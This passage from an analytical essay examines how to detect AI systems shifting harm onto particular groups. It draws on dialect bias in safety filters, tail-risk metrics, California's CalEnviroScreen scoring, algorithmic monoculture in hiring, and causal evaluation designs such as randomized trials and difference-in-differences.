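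The pattern has continued since GPT-2. *How AI Fails* (2025) tested a toxicity model and found more false alarms on African American English than on standard English at nearly every threshold, so changing the threshold would not have removed the gap. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters for image generators on prompts in five English dialects. One filter blocked harmless prompts 28 percentage points more often in Chicano English than in standard English. Another missed toxic prompts about two points more often when they were in dialect, which also leaves those users less protected. But a third safeguard, SLD, treated harmless prompts much the same across dialects, so filtering does not inevitably cause the problem.

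Some of the measured gaps come from the tests themselves. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people as hateful, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. When the researchers compared only matching sentences that differed in the group they named, the excess fell to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the 13 false alarms involved slurs that Black speakers have reclaimed, and only some groups have test items of this kind. Matching sentences is the right way to test whether a group's name sets off the filter, but the wrong way to estimate how often the filter silences people, because it leaves out reclaimed slurs, and people who use them do lose their posts.

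### The worst prompts and the worst-treated people

An average also hides how bad the worst replies are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average over a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. For example, one model might score 1 for harm on each of 100 prompts, while another scores 0 on 95 of them and 20 on the other five. Both average 1, but their CVaRs for the worst 5% are 1 and 20.

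Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, calculated this for eleven models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three AI judges rated each reply from 0 to 1 on four dimensions: bias, fairness, ethics and epistemic reliability, meaning whether the information is sound. If h_i is the harm rating on dimension i, the combined risk of a reply is

L = −Σ_i log(1 − h_i)

A harmless reply scores zero, and the total rises steeply as any rating approaches 1. A reply rated 0.5 on two dimensions and 0 on the others scores 1.39.

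Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now old models, had almost the same mean risk (0.449 and 0.463). On the worst 5% of prompts, the tail, Claude averaged 3.78 and Gemini 3.50, so the model with the slightly better mean had the worse tail. They are the only pair among the eleven models whose order changes when the ranking uses tail risk instead of mean risk, and the uncertainty ranges for their tails overlap. The paper's abstract mentions more than twofold differences in tail risk between models with similar averages, but its results contain no such pair. Checking tail risk is sensible when rare failures are severe, but on this evidence it would seldom have changed anyone's choice of model.

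CVaR can miss a group that is treated worse on average. Suppose a model answers 90 prompts from group A and ten from group B. Its harm score is 20 on five of group A's prompts, 0 on the other 85, and 3 on every prompt from group B. Group B's average harm is 3 and group A's is 1.1, yet none of group B's replies is among the worst five. The CVaR, here the average score of those five replies, is 20, and it would still be 20 if the developer fixed every reply to group B. Abhishek and colleagues explicitly leave fairness between groups of people out of scope, and their fairness rating assesses unequal treatment within a single reply.

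Weighting prompts by the seriousness of the setting does not show which groups are harmed. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models for bias and gave medical, legal, hiring and mental health tasks three times the weight of news summaries and general chat. The paper reports that GPT-4.1 came second without the weights and much lower with them. However, a plain average of the twelve published test scores puts it fifth, the same place as with the weights. The spread of GPT-4.1's scores is more informative than either total. It scored 0.77 out of 1 for film recommendations but 0.10 on one of the mental health tests.

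To calculate group harm rates for a chatbot already in use, an evaluator also needs to know how many conversations each group has, and usually only the company running the service has that information. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that model providers should disclose whom they serve, and that businesses building products on those models should disclose how they personalise replies. Kempermann and colleagues identify the EU's Digital Services Act as another possible way to get data, since it can give approved researchers access to data from very large online services.

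## Screening for people who already carry several burdens

The usage data that Raman and colleagues want companies to disclose would help only an evaluator who knew which groups to look for. Cumulative impact screening can identify those groups before a system has produced any results. Environmental agencies use it to find places where several kinds of pollution reach people who are already poor or ill, a combination known as a cumulative burden. Choosing groups in advance matters because an evaluator who chooses them after seeing the results can mistake chance for harm, or quietly drop a group whose figures are embarrassing.

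Conventional risk assessment usually examines one pollutant or source at a time. Regulators can therefore approve each of ten factories without noticing that all their fumes reach the same street. An audit of a single AI system has the same weakness when that system and others fail the same people.

### How California scores a neighbourhood

California's screening tool, CalEnviroScreen, dates from 2013 and was the first in the United States to cover a whole state. The state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) released version 5.0 in mid-2026, and *CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Technical Report* (August, Bangia and colleagues, 2026) explains the calculation. The tool covers about 9,100 census tracts, which typically have between 2,500 and 8,000 residents, and uses 23 indicators in four components. One component covers exposures to pollution, such as ozone and pesticides, and another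 covers environmental effects of pollution, such as nearby waste sites. The other two cover residents' health, including asthma and diabetes rates, and their social circumstances, including poverty and unemployment.

OEHHA converts each value into a percentile, the share of tracts with a lower value, because adding pounds of pesticide to heart attacks per 10,000 people would be meaningless. It then averages the percentiles within each component. Suppose a neighbourhood has these averages.

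| Component | Indicators | Average percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures | 8 | 70 |
| Environmental effects | 6 | 40 |
| Sensitive populations | 4 | 80 |
| Socioeconomic factors | 5 | 90 |

Environmental effects get half the weight of exposures, because a waste site shows that pollutants are present but not that anyone breathes or drinks them. The two halves of the score are therefore

Pollution burden = (70 + 0.5 × 40) / 1.5 = 60

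Population characteristics = (80 + 90) / 2 = 85

OEHHA divides each figure by the highest in the state, 82.39 for pollution and 96.71 for population, and multiplies by 10. This gives 7.28 and 8.79. The final score is their product, 64.0 out of a possible 100. A real tract in Parlier, a town southeast of Fresno, scores 60.41, which puts it in the top 5% of the state. Its traffic is light, at the 15th percentile, but its drinking water contamination, diabetes and poverty are all above the 97th.

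August and colleagues multiply the two halves because vulnerability seems to amplify the damage from pollution. In one study they cite, the association between fine particles and heart disease was 50% stronger among women in poorer neighbourhoods than among those in richer ones. Such findings are a good reason to expect an interaction, but they don't establish that doubling an average percentile doubles the harm.

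Percentiles also leave out the size of the differences between tracts. A tract at the 30th percentile for lead is not necessarily three times as affected as one at the 10th, and the worst tract in the state scores about the same whether it is slightly or vastly worse than the next. If the invented neighbourhood's water went from average to the most contaminated in California, its exposure score would rise by only about six points, because water is one of eight indicators. OEHHA accepts this because it wants to find places with many high readings instead of one extreme reading. Anyone looking for people at risk from a single disastrous system would need a separate check.

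For the same reason, the tool can't measure the effect of a policy. If pollution halved in every tract, all the percentiles would stay the same. August and colleagues warn against using the scores for before-and-after comparisons or forecasts.

### Rankings that depend on the method

In 2024 Huynh and colleagues criticised CalEnviroScreen because its rankings depend on arbitrary modelling choices. For example, adding the scores for pollution and population characteristics instead of multiplying them can change the order. If neighbourhood P scores 9 for pollution and 5 for population characteristics, and neighbourhood Q scores 6.8 and 7, adding puts P ahead by 14 to 13.8, but multiplying puts Q ahead by 47.6 to 45.

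Such reversals can affect funding. California designates tracts in the top quarter of scores as disadvantaged communities, according to the *CalEnviroScreen Comparison Analysis* by MTC/ABAG, the San Francisco Bay Area's planning agencies. The state uses the designation to direct money, so a tract just below the cutoff can miss out on funding because of the choice of weights.

August and colleagues concede that the scores are sensitive to the choice of indicators and to how OEHHA combines them, and they acknowledge the worry that this could exclude vulnerable communities or invite political manipulation. They reply that the method is simple, public and reproducible, that residents help to shape it, and that places with high readings on many indicators are likely to be identified anyway. This reply is convincing for a tract like Parlier but much weaker for one near the cut-off, where the choice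 of method can be arbitrary even though it is public.

The criticism matters less when the ranking is used to decide which groups to monitor. Funding one tract may mean not funding another, but monitoring an extra group only requires collecting some more data. An evaluator could calculate the ranking in several defensible ways and monitor every group that comes near the top in any of them. This would still miss groups for which nobody has an indicator, and the evaluator would have to search the outcome data to find those.

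### The tools in 2026

Version 5.0 of the California tool adds indicators for diabetes and for small sources of toxic air pollution, such as oil and gas wells. It does not yet include climate risks, which OEHHA plans to consider for version 6.0. The state has used the new scores to draft its first revision since 2022 of the list of disadvantaged communities, and invited comments until 14 August 2026, according to the California State Association of Counties' *CalEPA Releases Preliminary 2026 Disadvantaged Communities Designation for Public Comment* (2026).

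The federal government, by contrast, has removed screening tools. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened EJScreen to the public in 2015 and took it down on 5 February 2025. The map combined pollution measures with census data on poverty and race, whereas California's 23 indicators do not include race. *EPA Removes EJScreen from Its Website*, by the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative, describes it as a flagship tool for a first look at cumulative impacts. A co-founder of the same group told WBUR (2025), a Boston radio station, that the government had removed at least 16 tools related to the environment, health and equity by August that year.

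Volunteers have rebuilt the last version of EJScreen, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *"EPA Removes EJScreen From Its Website" (But Not From the Web)*, and the data company Social Explorer (2026) was offering an updated version in July 2026. But an unofficial copy does not restore the tool's role in government. In January 2026, the EPA proposed to end fast, free handling of records requests based on environmental justice. The agency argued that deciding which requests qualified took too much time without EJScreen, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Proposed Revision to FOIA Rule* (2026).

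### A precedent from pollution trading

California's cap-and-trade programme, introduced in 2013, resembles an AI system judged only on total risk. The state limits total greenhouse gas emissions, and companies trade permits to emit. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, but the chimneys that emit it also release fine particles and nitrogen oxides that harm people nearby. *Carbon Pricing, Co-Pollutants, and Climate Policy*, from the PERI research institute at the University of Massachusetts, reports that advocates for poor neighbourhoods feared trading would worsen existing disparities, while supporters expected lower carbon emissions to clean the air nearly everywhere.

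In theory, emissions trading can either widen or narrow the pollution gap between disadvantaged and other neighbourhoods. Companies that can cut emissions cheaply will do so, and those that can't will buy permits and continue to pollute. The gap widens if the companies buying permits are mostly upwind of disadvantaged people and narrows if they are mostly upwind of everyone else, as the economists Danae Hernandez-Cortes and Kyle Meng explain in a summary published by the University of California, Santa Barbara.

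In the first major study, *Carbon trading, co-pollutants, and environmental equity* (2018), Cushing, Blaustein-Rejto and colleagues compared emissions in 2011 and 2012 with those in 2013 to 2015. Regulated facilities were disproportionately in poor neighbourhoods with more residents of colour. After trading began, 52% of the facilities reported higher average greenhouse gas emissions within the state, and local pollutants tended to rise and fall with greenhouse gases. Neighbourhoods where emissions from nearby facilities rose had more poor residents and residents of colour than those where emissions fell.

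Hernandez-Cortes and Meng reached the opposite conclusion in *Do environmental markets cause environmental injustice?* (2023). They estimated that the programme cut emissions of greenhouse gases, particles and nitrogen oxides from their sample of industrial facilities by 3% to 9% a year between 2012 and 2017. The gap in exposure to particles and nitrogen oxides from those facilities narrowed by 6% to 10% a year.

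Much of the disagreement comes from using different baselines. Cushing and colleagues compared emissions with their earlier level, whereas Hernandez-Cortes and Meng used facilities outside the programme to estimate what emissions would have been without it. Suppose a plant's emissions rise from 100 to 104 while those of similar unregulated plants rise from 100 to 110. The first method correctly shows an increase of 4, and the second correctly shows a reduction of 6.

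The studies also located the harm differently. Cushing and colleagues looked at emissions near each neighbourhood, while Hernandez-Cortes and Meng modelled how the wind carries pollution and report that they could not have detected the narrowing otherwise. Their sample was also narrower, including only industrial facilities that no other part of the state's climate programme regulated, and it covered two more years.

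The second study has the more relevant baseline for judging whether the programme shifted risk, although its result depends on how well the unregulated facilities stand in for the regulated ones. The gap it reports is also an average, so it could narrow while pollution rose above the baseline in some disadvantaged neighbourhoods. Even this study therefore doesn't rule out a risk shift onto a smaller group.

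### From pollution to automated decisions

An AI version of the burden score would need four quantities: how often automated systems make decisions about a person, how often those decisions are wrong, how much damage a wrong one does, and how likely an appeal is to reverse it. They could be combined as

Expected lasting harm = Σ_j d_j × e_j × (1 − r_j) × s_j

where system j makes d_j decisions about the person each year, e_j is its rate of harmful errors, r_j is the chance that the person gets an error reversed, and s_j is the damage from an error that stands.

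Suppose one person relies on benefits, rents and applies for casual work, and so faces 12 automated decisions a year, while another faces two. Every system has a 5% error rate for both, so an auditor who checked each system separately would find no disparity in error rates. But the first person can expect 0.6 wrong decisions a year and the second 0.1. If the first gets 10% of errors reversed and the second 80%, then 0.54 and 0.02 wrong decisions a year remain, a 27-fold difference before accounting for any difference in susceptibility to harm.

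Unlike a percentile score, this one keeps its units, so it preserves the size of differences. It is hard to calculate because each operator sees only its own decisions, few people know how many systems have assessed them, and the harm from an eviction is hard to compare with the harm from losing a job. An evaluator without these data could use ranks instead, as OEHHA does, but would face the same disputes over weights.

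This calculation is still a proposal for AI, and so is the simpler option of matching users' addresses to existing CalEnviroScreen scores. Those scores would be weak evidence about any one person because they don't show differences within a census tract. But researchers have already tried one part of the approach, checking whether several systems fail in the same cases.

### Failed by every system

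*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) tested commercial systems that recognise speech, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text. For each of 11 datasets, it measured the share of items on which three competing systems all failed, and compared this with the product of their three error rates, which is the share expected if the systems failed independently.

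On one set of spoken digits, Microsoft's system had an error rate of 21.7%, IBM's 25.9% and Google's 47.2%. If their failures were independent, all three would fail on about 2.7% of recordings (0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472). All three failed on 12.9%, nearly five times as many. In all 11 datasets, joint failures were more common than they would be if failures were independent.

Improving one system did little to reduce the failures it shared with both competitors. These made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected, but only about 10% of its improvement. When an Amazon system became more accurate on Chinese reviews, it fixed 78 of these shared failures and created 78 new ones.

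The items in these tests were recordings, pictures and texts, not people, so the figures don't measure how many people are shut out. Someone whose voice all three systems fail to recognise once may be understood on the next attempt. All the systems may also fail on some items because those items are hard. Toups and colleagues found that joint failures were more common where human labellers disagreed, but also occurred on pictures that people found easy. Difficulty alone would explain the pattern only if about a quarter of items were roughly three and a half times as hard as average.

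In a second test, on 656 photographs of skin lesions, two diagnostic models both failed on the same photograph more often than they would have if their errors were independent, by 8.2 percentage points, for the darkest skin, and less often, by 1.5 points, for the lightest. Two dermatologists shared mistakes even more often than the models did, but their rate did not differ significantly by skin tone. Replacing doctors with several models might therefore reduce shared errors overall while concentrating the remaining ones on patients with dark skin. The evidence for this is limited, because the sample was small and the test did not follow any patients.

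The best evidence about real people comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used models from pymetrics, which score applicants on how they play a set of online games. On average, the models rejected 41.8% of the applicants for a position. Of people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four. The figure would be about 3% if each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants. Of those who applied to ten, 4% were rejected from all ten.

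These people were suitable for some jobs by the software's standards. When pymetrics reran its models on a random sample of 939 applicants, every applicant passed at least 52 of the 495 models. But if applicants had applied somewhat more widely than they did, they would have needed about 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

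Bommasani and colleagues argue that this pattern is distinctive to algorithmic hiring. Their evidence is an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented résumés to 108 large American companies. Rejections almost exactly matched the rate expected if each company decided independently. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the researchers had designed the résumés to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ, so human recruiters would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. The records also don't show which rejections were mistakes.

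*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) raises a more basic objection. If the number of jobs is fixed, shared software changes who misses out but does not leave more people unemployed, because a company whose first choices have gone elsewhere moves down its list. One shared algorithm is also far more likely to be biased against a group than 90 separate algorithms are to all be biased against it. On this account, the total harm from unemployment may stay the same while more of it falls on people the shared model ranks low. An evaluator would see this only by tracking those people across employers.

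### Different models, similar mistakes

Even if employers use language models from different vendors, the models may reject the same people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more closely matching errors, even when they came from different companies.

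Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 companies that each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the companies' interview decisions had been independent, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%.

Comparing systems in pairs is not enough to find the people whom all of them fail. Suppose three systems assess four people. System 1 fails Ann and Ben, system 2 fails Ann and Cal, and system 3 fails Ann and Dee. If system 3 instead fails Ben and Cal, its error rate is still 50% and each pair still shares exactly one failure, but nobody is failed by all three.

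In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models, from the strongest then available down to small ones, all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of maths problems. That is about two and a half times the rate that a standard calculation from their pairwise correlations predicted. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. An evaluator should therefore count joint failures directly rather than estimate them from pairwise correlations.

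Training that improves models' judgement can also lead more of them to reject the same candidates. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten models choose between pairs of invented job candidates, before and after post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions. After post-training, the models gave more weight to qualifications, but the share of candidates usually rejected by at least nine of the ten models rose from 5.6% to 17.3%.

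Most of that rise came from agreement about qualifications, which an employer might welcome. But the burden fell more heavily on older candidates, who faced near-universal rejection 20.1% of the time after training, compared with 14.5% for younger ones. Eight of the ten models also became less favourable to older people. The study used simplified profiles instead of full résumés, and models small enough to run on one chip. Its starting point is also not the baseline for a risk shift, because no employer would otherwise have used the untrained versions. Still, the results give evaluators a reason to include older applicants among the groups they monitor.

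### Reports of harm

Another way to choose groups is to look at who has already been harmed. *Why AI Harms Can't Be Fixed One Identity at a Time* (Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) analysed 5,300 reports about 1,200 events in the public AI Incident Database. A language model identified 1,513 harmed subjects and their characteristics with 98% accuracy. Age and political identity appeared about as often as race and gender. Certain combinations of characteristics amplified harm by up to three times: adolescent girls, lower-class people of colour and upper-class political elites.

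The presence of political elites on that list suggests that news coverage skews the data, since a fake video of a senator is more likely to make the news than a wrongly refused benefit claim. Incident counts also don't show the rate of harm in each group, because the database doesn't record how many people in each group encountered AI without being harmed. A group could appear often because AI harms it often, because it uses AI more, or because journalists write about it.

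*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and its entry in a database. Someone must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and then whoever maintains the database must pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. Differences between groups multiply across these stages. If one group's cases pass each filter 80% of the time and another's 60%, the first group will have 5.6 times as many entries for the same amount of harm. That is larger than the threefold amplification Bogucka and colleagues found.

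The choice of database matters too. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from a monitor run by the OECD and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. The paper avoids causal claims because incident reports are observational and vary in detail. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), an earlier analysis of the AI Incident Database, cautions that its results do not represent all harm from AI.

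Incident reports are still useful for adding groups to a watch list, since a documented harm to adolescent girls is enough reason to monitor them, but a group's absence from the reports doesn't justify leaving it off, because harms can go unreported. The classification paper describes a hypothetical credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. Nobody affected can afford to pursue a case, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

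## Measuring each group's change against a baseline

Once an evaluator has a list of groups to watch, comparing their harm rates after the AI system goes live will not reveal a risk shift, since group B at the clinic is worse off than group A under both X and Y. The evaluator needs each group's own change:

Δ_g = h_g(with AI) − h_g(without AI)

Here h_g(with AI) is group g's harm rate with the system, and h_g(without AI) is its baseline. Under System X, Δ is −5 per 1,000 for group A and +6 for group B. The baseline is hard to estimate because nobody can observe how people who had the system would have fared without it.

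Most published tests don't measure each group's change against a baseline. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 791 measures that computing researchers had proposed for checking AI against ethical principles. Most assessed the model or its output, and the review found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component to harm that users experienced.

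Comparing the gap between groups before and after a change doesn't show whether each group gained or lost. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024) simulated an algorithm that helps Swiss employment offices decide who gets job training. In one version, long-term unemployment fell from 43.6% to 40.9% among women and from 39.7% to 36.8% among men. Both groups gained, but the gap grew from 3.9 to 4.1 percentage points because men gained more. A gap can also stay almost the same while a group's outcomes change a lot. In *Redesigning Medicaid frailty algorithms*, a new method for identifying medically frail adults in the American public insurance programme raised the share of frail Hispanic enrollees it found by 14.1 percentage points, but their gap with white enrollees only moved from 10.2 to 10.4 points.

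### Choosing the baseline

Whether a group appears better or worse off can depend on the baseline. The Swiss version with the wider gap included a fairness constraint, which required the algorithm to identify the same share of women as of men among those who would actually stay unemployed. Without the constraint, the simulated rates were 40.4% for women and 37.2% for men. The constrained version left women better off than caseworkers' unaided decisions did, but 0.5 points worse off than the unconstrained algorithm would have. Men were 0.4 points better off with the constraint than without it.

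An office deciding whether to introduce an algorithm should compare it with what caseworkers do now, and an office choosing between two algorithms should also compare them with each other. Switching baselines after seeing the results can be misleading, because almost any system looks good against some baseline. The baseline should also reflect what people actually do, including their mistakes, and it should be compared with how they actually use the AI's advice.

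### Randomly assigning the AI's advice

The strongest design assigns the AI to cases at random. The two sets of cases are then alike on average in everything else, so the cases without AI are the baseline. Grimon and Mills used this design in their child protection trial.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) applied it to bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, a judge either releases an arrested person on a signature or demands cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score based on age and criminal history, recommends one or the other. In 1,891 first-arrest cases, whether the judge saw the recommendation was randomized.

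Even a trial like this faces the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes researchers can observe. If the judge demands cash bail, nobody learns whether the person would have stayed out of trouble if released on a signature. So the researchers can't count the needless demands for cash bail, but they can calculate how much the AI changed that number, as these invented figures show.

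| Per 1,000 cases | Judge alone | Judge with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Signature release, no new offence | 600 | 570 |
| Signature release, new offence | 150 | 130 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 300 |

Random assignment should give both sets the same number of people who would not offend if released on a signature. With AI, the judge correctly released 30 fewer of them, so 30 more must have faced needless bail. Harmful releases fell by 20. The AI therefore added a net ten errors per 1,000 cases, which we can calculate even though the total number of errors in each column is unknown. If a needless bail counts ℓ times as much as a harmful release, the change in harm is 30ℓ − 20, and the AI helps only if ℓ is below two-thirds. An evaluator can repeat this calculation for each group.

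The method assumes that the AI affects outcomes only through the judge's decision, so the arrested person must not learn what it recommended. It also assumes that advice in one case doesn't influence the judge's decision in the next. Both assumptions have to hold within each group. A judge who sees high scores for several young people might become stricter with all young people, including those whose scores the judge doesn't see. The trial would then understate the harm to the young, and the overall result might barely change.

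In Dane County, the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate overall or among white, non-white, male or female people. Without seeing it, the judge disagreed with it in about 30% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, which limited how much it could affect errors. The data were interim, and non-white women made up just 8% of cases, too few to rule out a shift of harm onto them.

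The trial never let the PSA decide alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for how its decisions would compare with the judge's. The range is narrower the more often the judge and the PSA agree. Even so, they found that the PSA alone would have required needless bail more often than the judge did, overall and for non-white and male people. A county that tested the score as advice and later automated the decision could not rely on the trial's reassuring result.

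### Staged roll-out

When random assignment is impractical, an organisation can introduce the AI in some places first. Suppose the clinic has many branches and starts using System X in half of them, just as a new mobile screening unit begins to lower rates everywhere. These are the cases per 1,000 people.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, branches with X | 12 | 5 | −7 |
| Group A, branches without X | 12 | 10 | −2 |
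| Group B, branches with X | 27 | 26 | −1 |
| Group B, branches without X | 27 | 20 | −7 |

At the branches with System X, group B's rate fell slightly, so a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that nobody was harmed. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change at the other branches:

Δ_g = (after − before, with AI) − (after − before, without AI)

For group A this gives −7 − (−2) = −5, and for group B it gives −1 − (−7) = +6. System X cancelled nearly all of the improvement group B would otherwise have had.

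The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the AI the rates would have changed by the same amount in both sets of branches. This assumption has to hold for group B separately. An evaluator who subtracted the average trend for all patients, a fall of 2.5, would estimate the harm to group B at 1.5 per 1,000, a quarter of the true figure.

The assumption is impossible to prove, but there are ways to test its plausibility. *When Less Is More* (2026), a study of a company that changed its staff's AI-use targets branch by branch, checks that the branches' earlier characteristics did not predict when they switched and that their trends had been similar beforehand. Someone looking for a risk shift would need to repeat such checks for each group. Places that adopted the AI early also make poor comparisons for later adopters, because the AI's effects on the early adopters may still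 be growing. *Certificates without Electrons?* (2026), a study of AI's demand for electricity, addresses this by comparing each new adopter only with places that have not yet adopted.

Some companies already introduce AI this way. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) applies the method to about 279,000 petitions on Change.org, which released an AI writing tool region by region. A company that released a tool this way could measure each group's change if it also knew which group each user belonged to.

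Measuring each group's change would also require knowing who was exposed to the AI. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) estimates the relationship between AI exposure and employment for 15 groups of workers, using five measures of exposure. For workers with disabilities, the estimate was positive with a measure based on consumer use of Claude and negative with a composite measure.

Difference-in-differences can also mislead when one group serves as the comparison for another, because the gap between them can shrink either when one group does better or when the other does worse. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared referrals of Black and white children before and after Allegheny County introduced its screening tool. The gap in investigation rates shrank by 31%. Using referrals that the law requires the county to investigate whatever the score, they also estimated that the gap in removals from home shrank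 by about 1.7 percentage points, or 48%. They then looked at errors within each group and found that needless investigations and missed cases had both become less common for Black and white children. This is better evidence against a risk shift than the narrower gap, although two of the three researchers had built the tool.

### Replaying past cases

Before deployment, an evaluator can run the system on old records and estimate what would have happened if people had followed it. Suppose clinic doctors gave check-ups to 40% of people in group B. The harm rate was 5 per 1,000 among those checked and 30 per 1,000 among the rest, or 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 30 = 20 per 1,000 overall. If System X would have given check-ups to only 16%, the estimated harm rate is 0.16 × 5 + 0.84 × 30 = 26 per 1,000.

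Zezulka and Genin give the general version. For each kind of person x in group g, and each possible decision d, it combines three quantities:

h_g(with AI) = Σ_x Σ_d P(x | g) × P_new(d | g, x) × h(g, x, d)

The first is how common that kind of person is in the group, the second is how often the new system would make that decision about them, and the third is how often such people were harmed after that decision in the past.

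The prediction depends on four assumptions. First, the records must contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. If doctors gave some patients check-ups because they looked frail, and the records didn't mention frailty, the people whom System X newly turns away would be at higher risk than those who went without check-ups before. The true rate would then exceed 26. Second, each decision must have been made before for similar people in the same group. The records can't show how women would fare in a programme that had never admitted any. Third, the mix of people must stay the same. Fourth, the effect of each decision must stay the same. A training course that helps its graduates take jobs from other applicants, for example, would help them less if everyone attended it.

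A replay can find a shift that does not happen in practice. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied an algorithm that advises judges on sentencing. In their simulations, following it strictly would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people, which is a risk shift onto the young if the harm is time in custody. In practice, judges departed from the advice so often that incarceration did not detectably fall. The simulation still identified a group that would need protection if judges began to follow the algorithm more closely.

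### Comparing with published human rates

The weakest design compares the AI with a published figure for human performance, as developers of driverless cars often do. It assumes that the figure covers similar people under similar conditions and counts the same harms. Published rates are often averages, which makes them unreliable for any one group. If the clinic compared everyone with the overall rate of 11 per 1,000, System Y would appear to harm group B, even though it reduced that group's rate from 20 to 16.

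Another problem is that human rates from laboratory studies may make human decisions look more accurate than they are, which would make an AI appear to harm groups that it actually helps. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in the courts, that volunteers in these studies usually receive a short, tidy list of relevant facts. In one well-known study, they also learned after each prediction whether it was right. Real judges work with police reports and much irrelevant detail, and get no such feedback.

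### What hidden outcomes still allow

Without an experiment, evaluators see outcomes only for the people judges released, a problem known as selective labels. The larger the share of a group that judges jailed, the more outcomes are missing for it. Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 people in one group and 140 of them offend again, while in another group they release 500 of 1,000 and 100 offend again. The rate among those released is 20% in both groups, but nobody knows what the people in jail would have done. If everyone had been released, between 140 and 440 people could have offended again in the first group, and between 100 and 600 in the second.

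The range narrows if the evaluator makes an assumption about the missing cases. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) recommends stating a limit on how much they could differ from the observed cases, then reporting the range that follows. If people in jail would have offended at between one and two times the rate of those released, the ranges become 200 to 260 and 200 to 300. The strictest assumption is that released and jailed people with the same recorded characteristics would behave alike if released, which reduces each range to a single number. This assumption fails if judges notice warning signs that are not in the file.

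Random assignment can sometimes supply the missing evidence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study in which Kleinberg and colleagues used the random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges. They could learn about people whom only the strict judges would have jailed by studying similar people whom the lenient judges released. In simulations, an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%, while reducing racial disparities. For this method to work within a group, some judges must be lenient towards that group. A judge who releases many white defendants but few Black ones provides little evidence about the Black defendants in jail.

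Evaluators can occasionally recommend a change without knowing the missing outcomes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows how to test whether the current algorithm could be the best available under some possible set of missing outcomes. If it could not, the paper's method constructs an algorithm that makes fewer errors for both groups without widening the gap between their selection rates, whatever the missing outcomes were.

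### When the mix of people changes

A total can also fall because different people are using the service. Suppose a second clinic introduces an AI system and records these results.

| | Share of patients before | Share after | Cases per 1,000 before | Cases per 1,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 90% | 10 | 11 |
| Group B | 40% | 10% | 20 | 22 |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 14 | 12.1 |

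The rate rose by 10% in both groups, yet the overall rate fell. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happened because the clinic now sees fewer patients from the group with the higher rate. The change in the total splits into two parts:

change in total = Σ_g (average share × change in rate) + Σ_g (average rate × change in share)

where each average is midway between the before and after figures. The rate part is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = +1.25. The composition part is 10.5 × 0.3 − 21 × 0.3 = −3.15. Together they make −1.9, the fall from 14 to 12.1. Only the rate part describes what happened to people's risk. With the original mix of patients, the overall rate would have risen to 15.4.

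Researchers can adjust for changes in the mix of patients. *Guiding Clostridioides difficile Infection Prevention Efforts in a Hospital Setting With AI* matched patients from before and after the AI's introduction by characteristics such as age, race and recent hospital stays. This removes the effect of changes in those characteristics, but not of anything else that changed at the hospital over the same period. *Implementation of a national AI technology program on cardiovascular outcomes*, a study of AI heart scans in England, found that the average deprivation score of patients' areas was almost identical before and after, at 20.61 and 20.52, and concluded that access was non-discriminatory. The similar averages make a composition effect less likely, but they don't show whether patients from poor areas benefited as much as others.

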